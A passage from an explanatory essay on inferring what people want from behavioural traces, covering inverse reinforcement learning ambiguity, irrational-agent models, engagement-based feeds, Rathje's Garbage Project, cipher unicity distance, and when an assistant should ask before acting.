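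The mistakes were mostly in interpretation. The system detected that one man spent time on both research and cooking with friends, and treated the cooking as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. The system also inferred that a woman browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work. She considered this a misreading of habits she was barely aware of.

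The system got several statements about a student in the second group wrong because it had watched her only during spring break. They fit her that week, but she didn't think they described her in general. Archaeologists usually have the opposite problem, because their layers mix the remains of many years. A longer recording would probably have corrected the statements about the student. It might not help when two motives lead to the same behaviour for as long as anyone watches. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved results about how often that happens.

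## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have proved that an observer who has watched a person long enough to predict everything they will do may still be unable to tell what the person wants, because many reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour (equifinality). More recordings of the same kind would not make the reward identifiable.

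### Two doors to one armchair

In an invented example, Nora walks from her hall to her armchair every evening. One door leads through the kitchen and the other through the study, and she always takes the kitchen door. The table gives four reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every step. A rational person takes the route with the higher total.

| Reward function | Kitchen door | Kitchen to armchair | Kitchen total | Study door | Study to armchair | Study total |
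|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubled | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shifted | 2 | 0 | 2 | 11 | −10 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four fit what Nora does. Even the row of zeros fits, because if nothing matters to her, no route is better than the one through the kitchen.

We could rule out the zeros by assuming, as Shah and colleagues did about Alice, that people choose almost at random between equally good options. Someone who chose this way would take the kitchen door ten evenings in a row only about once in a thousand times. But this relies on an assumption about how Nora chooses, and it still wouldn't rule out the shifted row, which has the same totals as the original.

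Some changes to a reward function never alter the best behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Adding the same amount to every step is another, as long as all the routes have equally many steps. The shifted row comes from a less obvious kind of change, called potential-based shaping, which gives each place a number c and uses it to adjust the rewards:

new reward = old reward + c(place she leaves) − γ × c(place she enters)

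γ is how much she values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. In the table, γ is 1, and c is −10 for the study and 0 everywhere else. Entering the study therefore gains 10 points and leaving it loses them, so the total for the route stays the same.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that such shifts also leave the choices of a roughly rational person unchanged. It describes one reward that always fits such a person, the logarithm of each action's probability, which only restates their habits. If Nora took the kitchen door nine evenings in ten, rewards of log 0.9 for that door and log 0.1 for the other would reproduce her behaviour exactly.

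To get a unique answer, researchers add a condition. Economists often assume that doing nothing has a reward of zero. In Nora's house, a researcher might assume that walking from either room to the armchair is worth nothing, which excludes the shifted row. The condition may be sensible, but it comes from the researcher's knowledge of the subject, and Nora's behaviour can't confirm it.

### When the ambiguity does harm

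As long as the house stays the same, a robot helping Nora can use any of the first three rows, and the ambiguity is harmless because they all rank the routes in the same order. Then builders move a wall so that the study door opens directly onto the armchair. Nobody has to walk out of the study any more, so the −10 disappears. The kitchen still scores higher under the original row, by 2 to 1, but the study now scores higher under the shifted row, by 11 to 2. A robot that had learned the shifted row would send Nora the wrong way.

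An observer who knows an agent's goal can have the same trouble if they don't know its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients well as it can. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Hospitals then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease, either of which the AI might have learned. The table shows how often each treatment works under each model.

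| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, according to either model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The models make the same predictions about everything the AI has seen but imply different choices for the next treatment. In training, only two patients in five had the blood pressure that the drug produces. For those patients, treatment B always worked and treatment A worked half the time. Nobody saw how the other three in five would respond at that blood pressure, so the AI could hold any belief about their response without contradicting the data.

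Watching the AI still narrows the possible range of the advantage it sees in treatment B, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, but this doesn't rule out either choice. The range would have been narrower if more of the patients in training had had that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't rule out any decision if they know only that something about the patients will change, and not what.

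They also prove that observers can never conclude from an AI's behaviour that it intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair. By their definition, an AI intends to be fair if it believes that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. That belief is about something that didn't happen, and every pattern of behaviour is consistent with it. Beliefs about harm are a little easier to infer, because behaviour does put limits on them.

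### Moving the wall on purpose

For the same reason, new situations are useful as experiments. If Nora still takes the kitchen door after the builders have left, the shifted row is wrong, because it predicted the study. In the room with the toy train and the batteries, adding a dustbin would help show whether the resident wanted the train to run or just to get rid of a battery. Owen and Darwin used a similar comparison when they looked for skull sutures in animals that hatch from eggs.

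In theory, an observer who saw what a perfectly rational person did in every possible environment could remove all ambiguity about that person's goals except harmless rescaling, such as the doubled row. In practice, nobody can vary a person's environment that thoroughly, but even a few well-chosen changes can exclude many goals. Bellot and colleagues find that they can predict an AI's behaviour more precisely with data from several environments.

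The argument assumes that Nora has the same goal in every house and that she is good at getting what she wants. Real people may want different things in different places, as the student whom Zhao and colleagues recorded during spring break probably did.

### The person who gets everything wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that last assumption. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and several combinations of reward function and planner produce Nora's evening walk.

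| What Nora wants | How she chooses | What she does | Where a helpful robot would send her |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go through the kitchen | Picks the best option | Takes the kitchen door | Kitchen |
| To go through the study | Picks the worst option | Takes the kitchen door | Study |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the kitchen door out of habit | Takes the kitchen door | Either |
| To go through the study | Gives in to the thought of the fridge | Takes the kitchen door | Study |

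Moving the wall can't help us tell the first two rows apart. Any change that would make a rational Nora switch doors would also make the anti-rational Nora switch, because reversing both the goal and the way of choosing cancels out, like multiplying by −1 twice. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore exactly 1 in every house, as it is between Louca and Pennell's congruent histories.

Every possible reward function fits a person's behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and does what the person was seen to do. If a robot has to guess what Nora wants, then whatever it decides to do for her, some goal that fits her behaviour makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst it could have made.

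Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out that Nora is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, because its program needs only two extra minus signs. Some empty explanations are among the simplest of all, such as that she wants nothing and acts from habit, or that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing. Both need little more than a list of her actions.

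A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation of one person's behaviour would have to specify the strength of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic explanation to be longer than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the empty ones.

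They argue for this last step but don't prove it. The measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. But the anti-rational explanation is enough to make their main point, because in any reasonable language it is about as short as the true one and implies the opposite action.

Physicists can usually ignore ties like this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's two authors, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour one theory over the other, so an engineer could use either and get the same results. Two accounts of what a person wants can also make identical predictions, but an AI would act very differently depending on which one it used. A comment on the post gives the example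 of somebody who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. Perhaps they would rather not need the coffee, but similar reasoning might lead an AI to decide that they really want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

Nearly everyone would accept the first suggestion as possible and reject the second, although behaviour alone doesn't favour either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observing behaviour can't supply them. People don't agree on all of them, though. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people may describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

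### Ignorance and weak will

One way forward is to write some of those assumptions into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, made an early attempt. They allowed for false beliefs and for weak will, which they represented by hyperbolic discounting:

present value = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The constant k sets how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, 100 dollars now is worth 100, and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the 100. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth about 3.2, and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth about 3.4. A month ahead, the same person prefers to wait the extra day for the 110 dollars, but when day 30 comes they take the 100.

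Evans and colleagues applied this to someone walking through a small town to get lunch. The walker would rather eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop. A naive walker takes the short way, expecting to resist, and ends up eating doughnuts. A sophisticated walker knows this would happen and goes the long way round.

In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two days out of three and on the other day took the long way to the café. A model that treats mistakes as random noise infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, because the detour makes most sense for somebody trying to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 27 (54%) also thought the walker preferred the café. The researchers present this as agreement with the model, but the result is too close to an even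 split to show what people generally infer.

Their other experiments show how much people's explanations depend on what they already know. People who had seen the walker go to the café before mostly blamed temptation when the walker stopped for doughnuts. Without that history, people more often suggested a false belief (the walker didn't know that a nearer doughnut shop was open) or an ordinary preference (the walker liked the second shop better). The model ranked the same three explanations highest, and like the people, it could not single one out.

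The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by allowing only a short list of ways people can go wrong, which doesn't include wanting the opposite of what one does. This is reasonable, but any bias missing from the list will look like a preference. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of how people behave almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Evans and colleagues also could compare their answers only with human opinion, because an invented walker has no real preferences. If the people shared a mistaken assumption with the model, the comparison would not have revealed it.

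### Learning from cases with known goals

Schwarzer and colleagues start with many cases in which they know both the behaviour and the reward, and train a neural network to infer the reward directly from the behaviour, without trying to list people's biases. Actualistic research in archaeology follows the same logic.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and put it in a particular place, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards that place, like a person pointing. The network inferred a reward from these gestures, and the researchers used that reward to train a new robot. On a scale where 1 means the object reached its goal, the new robot scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.90 for robots trained with the true reward. Robots that only imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

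In an easier task, the arm in some demonstrations consistently reached for a point some distance from the goal or, in the most extreme version, for the goal's mirror image. This is close to the anti-rational Nora, yet the network could still learn accurate rewards because it could learn from the known cases how the error worked. Random errors were harder to correct for than consistent ones.

So researchers can tell a rational person from an anti-rational one if they have examples of behaviour labelled with what the person wanted. Schwarzer and colleagues got theirs from a simulator, which stores the true reward, and used up to 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations of each. The method works only if the new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples. Researchers can know what people are trying to do by giving them tasks, but they would have to assume that people make the same mistakes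 when pursuing their own wishes. If they asked experts to label what people want in ordinary life, the data would include the experts' normative assumptions.

### Working with a range of answers

When several rewards fit the evidence, most programs pick one and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping them all and choosing the answer whose worst possible error across the set is smallest. That error depends on what the answer is used for, so the method measures how harmful the ambiguity is for a particular use.

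In one example, a simulated person steers along a three-lane road scattered with balls, squares and triangles, each of which has some value to them. The program has to estimate how much more the person would like always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence, including a demonstration and some comparisons, the difference could still be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The program gives the midpoint, 0.2, as its estimate and 0.82 as the largest possible error. A program that picked the objects' values at random from those that fit the evidence could be wrong by about 1.64.

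The range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't even show which way the person would rather steer. The midpoint is on the correct side only by luck. The method lets us see that the answer isn't good enough to act on if the choice matters, and measure how much more evidence would help.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. Constructing the set requires an assumption about how the person's choices relate to their wishes, for example that a demonstration falls short of the best possible one by no more than a certain amount. Without an assumption of this kind, the set would contain every reward function, and the warning would be the same for everybody.

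### Why a cipher can be checked

AI systems have recently done very well at another kind of inference from old traces, solving historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that people using general AI models have solved dozens of them. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It took six hours and required learning very little about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers and checked the solution, says AI has cracked most of the list since mid-September.

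A codebreaker also works backwards to something hidden in a writer's mind, and has two unknowns, the message and the key. But a correct solution to a long cipher needs little outside confirmation, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out why in the 1940s.

Shannon used the example of a text in which every letter has moved the same number of places along the alphabet. There are only 26 keys, so a codebreaker can try them all. With one letter of text, every key gives a possible reading. After four letters, only "crea" and "pern" were still plausible, and "pern", the wrong reading, was more likely, at 63%. The fifth letter turned them into "creas", as in "creases", and "pernf", which is not part of any English phrase, so only one key was left.

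This works because English is redundant, meaning that most strings of letters aren't English. By Shannon's estimate, each further letter removes about four fifths of the wrong keys that had still given a sensible reading. The length at which only one key is likely to remain is the unicity distance:

unicity distance ≈ log(number of keys) ÷ redundancy per letter

If each letter of the alphabet can stand for any other, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. The logarithm of that number is 26.6. Dividing it by the redundancy of English, about 0.7 per letter on the same scale, gives 38 letters as the length at which only one key is likely to fit. The real figure is nearer 27, because a short text doesn't use the whole alphabet and the key for the unused letters doesn't matter. So a solution that makes sense of several hundred letters is almost certainly right, while one that makes sense of only 15 may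 be the codebreaker's own invention. Some ciphers on Tomokiyo's list are still unsolved, and he thinks they may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant material to work with.

In this comparison, the goal is the message and the planner is the key. A wrong key turns a long text into nonsense, but a wrong goal with a suitable planner reproduces a person's behaviour perfectly, however long the record is. The difference lies in the size of the key. A clerk in Napoleon's army had to use one key for a whole dispatch, and the general had to be able to reverse it. If the clerk had used a new random shift for each letter of the alphabet he wrote, the five letters in Shannon's example could have stood for "peace", "enemy" or any other five-letter word, and a longer text would not have helped. An unrestricted planner is like the second kind of key because it can have a separate rule for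 every situation.

Limiting the planner to a few known biases, as Evans and colleagues did, makes the key smaller, so additional behaviour can rule out more goals. Codebreakers have good independent reasons to expect a small key, because somebody designed the cipher for another person to read, but nobody designed human behaviour to reveal what people want. A wrong goal is also harder to recognise than a nonsense word like "pernf", because people want such a variety of things that a strange goal isn't obviously a mistake.

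Even a perfect solution recovers only what the writer wrote. The letter of 1809 gives the positions of French and allied troops, but a historian still has to infer what Napoleon meant to do with them.

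## What changes when the record is digital and the person can be asked?

An AI system can usually ask its user what they intend, whereas nobody can ask Napoleon what he meant to do with his troops. The system also has a far more detailed record than any archaeologist has. But digital records have gaps too, and people's answers about their intentions are often wrong.

### What a log leaves out

Computer logs avoid some of the problems archaeologists have with soil. Every entry has a timestamp, so habits from different years don't merge into one layer. Entries also don't rot, so they stay complete until somebody deletes them.

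Most human activity never enters a log. The recorder that Zhao and colleagues used to infer people's motives took screenshots in response to keystrokes and mouse clicks. Someone who read a contract for twenty minutes without touching the computer might leave only a screenshot or two, and thinking it over on a walk would leave none. Activities that need a lot of typing or clicking fill the log, and they may not be the ones the person cares about most.

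The same recorder threw away screenshots that showed web addresses classed as sensitive. This protects users, but it also removes some of the screenshots that would best explain the rest. If the list included a hospital's website, a woman who spent a week arranging treatment might appear to have neglected her work for no reason.

A company's rules determine which digital records survive, much as carnivores and acid soil determine which bones do. In an invented example, a shop deletes searches after 90 days but keeps purchases for years. One customer has searched for guitars every week for five years and bought two kitchen items a year. The shop's records now contain about 13 searches and 10 purchases, a ratio of 1.3 to 1, when the true ratio is 26 to 1. This distortion is easier to correct than the one in the counts of stone blades, because the shop can look up its deletion rule and compare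 searches and purchases over the same 90 days.

A shared device can record several people's activity in one history. If a father watches cookery videos on the family tablet and his daughter watches videos of trains, a system that assumes one user may combine the two and infer an interest that neither of them has. The times of the entries can help to separate their viewing, except on evenings when they watch together.

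A log also begins only when somebody installs the software, and by then the user may have made many of the choices that would explain their habits. A log of only a few days may describe an unusual week, as it did for the student whose profile came from her spring break. A user who never opens a feature may dislike it or never have come across it, just as the far-away vase survived because nobody walked near it.

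### Evidence the system helped to make

Unlike the Ice Age hunters archaeologists study, a music service's users can react to the theory about them, and they do so every day because it determines what they see.

Suppose people who love jazz play it 80% of the time, wherever it appears in a list of suggestions. People who don't care what they hear play it 60% of the time if it is at the top and 10% if it is further down. When somebody picks jazz from low on the list, the likelihood ratio in favour of a jazz lover is 8. When the service has put jazz at the top, the ratio is only about 1.3. Five choices from the top therefore favour a jazz lover by about 4 to 1. A service that ignored its own influence would use the ratio of 8 each time, arrive at a figure above 32,000 to 1, and keep putting jazz at the top.

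To avoid this, the service has to record what it showed people as well as what they chose. It can also occasionally randomize the order, which works like moving the wall in Nora's house.

Systems that keep notes on their users can also treat their own guesses as evidence. If an assistant stores an inaccurate summary of a diary entry beside the original, a later search of its memory finds both, and the assistant may treat them as two sources. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), Alpay and Alpay propose tracing each item back to the original records it came from, so that five summaries of one diary entry count as one source.

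They also tested whether labelling the summaries is enough. They gave a very small language model 32 invented cases, with questions such as whether somebody had authorised a registration, and added summaries that contradicted the original record. The model answered each question twice, with the two options swapped the second time, so guessing would get about 32 of the 64 answers right. The table shows how many it got right.

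| What the model received | No summaries | One summary | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records without source labels | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| Records with source labels | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Records with source labels, summaries removed | 45 | 45 | 45 |

With five copies, the model did no better than guessing on the labelled records, despite instructions to give priority to the originals. The bottom row had to stay constant, because removing the summaries left the model with the same text each time. This model was weak even without summaries, changing its answer in 19 of the 32 labelled cases when the options swapped places. A much stronger model might cope better with the labels. Removing the summaries doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it requires somebody to have labelled them correctly, and it would not help if the model had already learned from them in training.

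An inference can also change the person it describes. Someone who reads that they measure themselves against their peers may start to notice when they do, and then agree with the description more strongly a month later. That agreement is weaker evidence for the inference than a matching self-description given before they read it.

People may also behave differently because they know somebody will look at the traces they leave, as the snack thieves in Teo and colleagues' experiment did. People with less to hide may do this too. Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after news of US government surveillance broke in June 2013. Somebody who stops reading about a subject for fear of being watched leaves the same log as somebody who has lost interest.

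### Clicks as evidence of wants

Even a complete log that the system had not influenced would show only what people did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. A host who goes by behaviour alone will refill it, even if the host's only aim is to please the guest.

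Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self wants to see a certain amount and then stop. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q, and the impulsive self takes over with probability p. If the reflective self thinks the visit is worthwhile, this gives

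average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is the number of items the user wants, and the second is the number they see after they have had enough. The table uses invented figures, in which each item the user wants adds 2 points and every item subtracts 1 point for the time it takes.

| Feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
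| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More worthwhile posts | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| More compulsive posts | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Even more compulsive posts | 10 | 12 | 22 | −2 |

The second and third feeds have the same average session length, so a platform that looks only at that average can't tell which change helped its users. The fourth feed would produce the longest sessions, but a user who could foresee this would not open it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

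An experiment could distinguish the second feed from the third. If the platform inserted a pause for users to reflect on whether to continue, sessions would become shorter on the third feed but not on the second.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Most people would accept it for decisions about eating crisps, but it is less obviously right for somebody who plans to watch serious documentaries every evening and enjoys watching football much more.

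Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that the same mistake occurs wherever a system predicts behaviour when its designers wanted to know what was in somebody's mind. A program trained to predict what radiologists will write about an X-ray also learns the mistakes they make when tired. Studies suggest errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift, yet the training data usually don't record how long the radiologist had been working. Training on more X-rays would make the program better at predicting what radiologists write, including these mistakes. To recover the radiologists' expertise, its designers would need to know how tiredness affects what they write.

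### Asking people about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between clicks and stated wants on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users to install a browser extension. The extension covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user, largely by predicting what they would engage with. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

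Overall, users liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers typically varied). But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, and rated them much angrier, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses the tweets than when the newest come first.

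So engagement is some evidence of what people want, but it was misleading about political tweets. The differences in what people wanted were small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged the tweets one at a time in a survey, which may make people more high-minded than they are when browsing at leisure.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's answers. The top ten contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But nearly all the reduction came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. What people say they want may be a better guide to what they value on reflection, but that can include seeing their opponents insulted.

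*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why engagement can mislead. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between users' values and the posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30. The match between users' values and those the algorithm promoted from among these posts averaged −0.15.

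Likes and reposts mostly matched people's values, but replies matched them much less well, and among Democrats the match was slightly negative. People often reply because they disagree. An angry reply and an enthusiastic one have different motives, but an algorithm that only counts replies treats them the same. Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Democrats may therefore have argued with posts they disliked and been shown more of them as a result. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has tested this explanation causally, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. A repeat of the study again found that the algorithm worked against Democrats' values, but for Republicans the match was slightly positive.

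### The Garbage Project

Asking people has long been a standard method in social science, and the archaeologist William Rathje did some of the best work on how far to trust their answers. He was a Maya specialist at the University of Arizona when some of his students compared rubbish from different neighbourhoods for a term paper. *William L. Rathje, Father of Garbology* (Schiffer, 2015) recounts how this led him to found the Garbage Project in 1973. The city of Tucson delivered bags of household rubbish to a yard, where student volunteers sorted, counted and weighed the contents.

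For some studies, the project also interviewed the households whose rubbish it sorted. People reported eating 80% less candy than their bins suggested and 311% more cottage cheese, or about four times as much.

People's answers about alcohol are also unreliable. *From Tikal to Tucson* (1981), a profile of Rathje, reports that the three Tucson districts whose residents admitted to drinking the least beer had the most beer cans per household in their rubbish. This comparison is between districts, so it doesn't show that the same people drank the beer and denied it. But surveys elsewhere also underestimate drinking. *Underreporting in alcohol surveys* (2015) puts the usual shortfall at about 40% to 50%, and researchers often correct for it using sales or tax figures.

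Rubbish is also an imperfect record of what a household consumes. A beer can may belong to a guest, and food eaten in a restaurant or composted never reaches the bin. *A Household Garbage Analysis* therefore used a postal questionnaire to ask households whether they composted and how often they ate out. The answers helped to explain the weight of the rubbish. The questionnaire supplied information missing from the traces, unlike the interviews about candy, in which the answers were corrected using the traces.

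Interviews and refuse studies work well together because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Embarrassment leads people to underreport candy, but the wrappers usually still end up in the bin. Composting removes vegetable peelings from the bin without giving people a reason to misreport how many vegetables they eat. When the two methods disagree, the direction of the error is often predictable. Rathje wanted refuse studies to supplement interviews, not replace them, and he was interested in what the disagreements meant.

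Traces also left Rathje with questions about motives. During a beef shortage in 1973, Tucson households threw away 9% of the beef they bought, compared with 3% afterwards. Rathje suggested that people had bought large amounts and unfamiliar cuts that they could not store or cook properly. This is plausible, but a wrapper shows only the cut, weight, price and date, which don't establish why somebody bought the beef. Asking the households at the time would have been a good way to check.

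People can usually explain a single act, such as buying a brisket in a panic, but find it harder to explain a lasting pattern in their own behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to infer motives from what appears on people's screens. If a system asks someone why they keep putting off a task, they may have no answer, or may make one up on the spot.

### Whether to act, ask or leave it alone

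Answers to narrower questions, such as which of two files somebody meant, are much more reliable. But AI assistants have tended to guess rather than ask. In 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported that assistants in chat logs were about a third as likely as people to initiate clarification.

Asking takes the user's time and attention, but so does correcting a wrong guess. Also in 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues trained an assistant to aim for a good result over the whole conversation instead of a good next reply, which made it more likely to ask questions. In a test with 201 people, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The training also changed other parts of the assistant's behavior, so asking may not account for all of the gain. Both studies used models that are now old.

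Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a mistake would do. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that its user wants something done. Doing it correctly would save her 10 minutes. Answering a question takes her 1 minute, and she gives the wrong answer one time in 100 because she isn't paying attention. The table shows the minutes she gains on average from each policy.

| Task | Cost of a mistake | Act without asking | Ask first | Do nothing |
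|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file to another folder | 2 minutes | 8.8 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Send a draft to a client | 300 minutes | −21 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Permanently delete old photographs | 10,000 minutes | −991 | −2.1 | 0 |

The assistant should move the file, ask about the draft and leave the photographs alone. With these figures, asking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 11 minutes. At 99% confidence, a mistake would have to waste nearly two hours.

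For the photographs, even her permission isn't reliable enough, because one careless "yes" would do so much damage. But the assistant could move them to a folder that keeps them for a month. If she can then undo a mistake by restoring them in only 2 minutes, the assistant can act without asking. Making an action reversible can therefore be more useful than learning more about what somebody wants.

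All of this depends on the 90% being right. An overconfident assistant will send drafts that nobody wanted sent, and an underconfident one will ask so often that people stop reading its questions. Shaikh and colleagues' general user model would be a poor guide because its confidence in statements based on screenshots was unreliable. The arithmetic also includes only the user's minutes, but some mistakes harm other people.

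Leaving a question open is different from doing nothing. Alpay and Alpay's system returns "unresolved" when the evidence fits more than one preference, and they stress that this is not a recommendation to postpone. If a cheap fare expires at midnight and an assistant does nothing because it can't tell whether its user wants to travel, it has in effect decided that she won't get that fare. It would do better to tell her that the fare is about to expire and that it doesn't know whether she wants it.

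### Consent

Alpay and Alpay's main example shows why some decisions need explicit permission, however strong the evidence. A diarist enjoys a meal with two missionaries and keeps attending their church, but hasn't decided whether to be baptised. A system might reasonably infer from the diary that the diarist likes the community, and might even predict baptism correctly. But none of this is consent, so the system should not tell the church to expect a new member. Alpay and Alpay would require a separate instruction from the diarist before any such step, and a sentence in the diary such as "I should agree" would not count.

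Permission to collect a record is also not permission to infer everything it might reveal. The Garbage Project's sorters recorded no names or addresses. Schiffer reports that when the project asked households to join studies that combined rubbish sorting with interviews, most people didn't mind the sorting but many objected to the interviews. They may have disliked the interruption more than the loss of privacy, or they may not have realised how much their rubbish could reveal. People who agree to screen recording are probably in a similar position, since few can foresee what a language model will conclude from a month of screenshots.

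European law puts some limits on the conclusions drawn about people. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information counts as sensitive if it can indirectly reveal something like a person's sexual orientation. The case concerned publishing the name of somebody's partner. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions at work or school from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Guessing from screenshots that an employee is unhappy in her job probably falls outside that ban, but the general rules on personal data still apply.

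The record often includes people other than the one who gave consent. A screenshot of an email contains the words of whoever wrote it, and a system that builds a profile of its user can learn nearly as much about a spouse or a close colleague. The system can ask its user what someone else's ambiguous message meant, but the user can only guess, and the writer may not know that anyone is collecting evidence about them.
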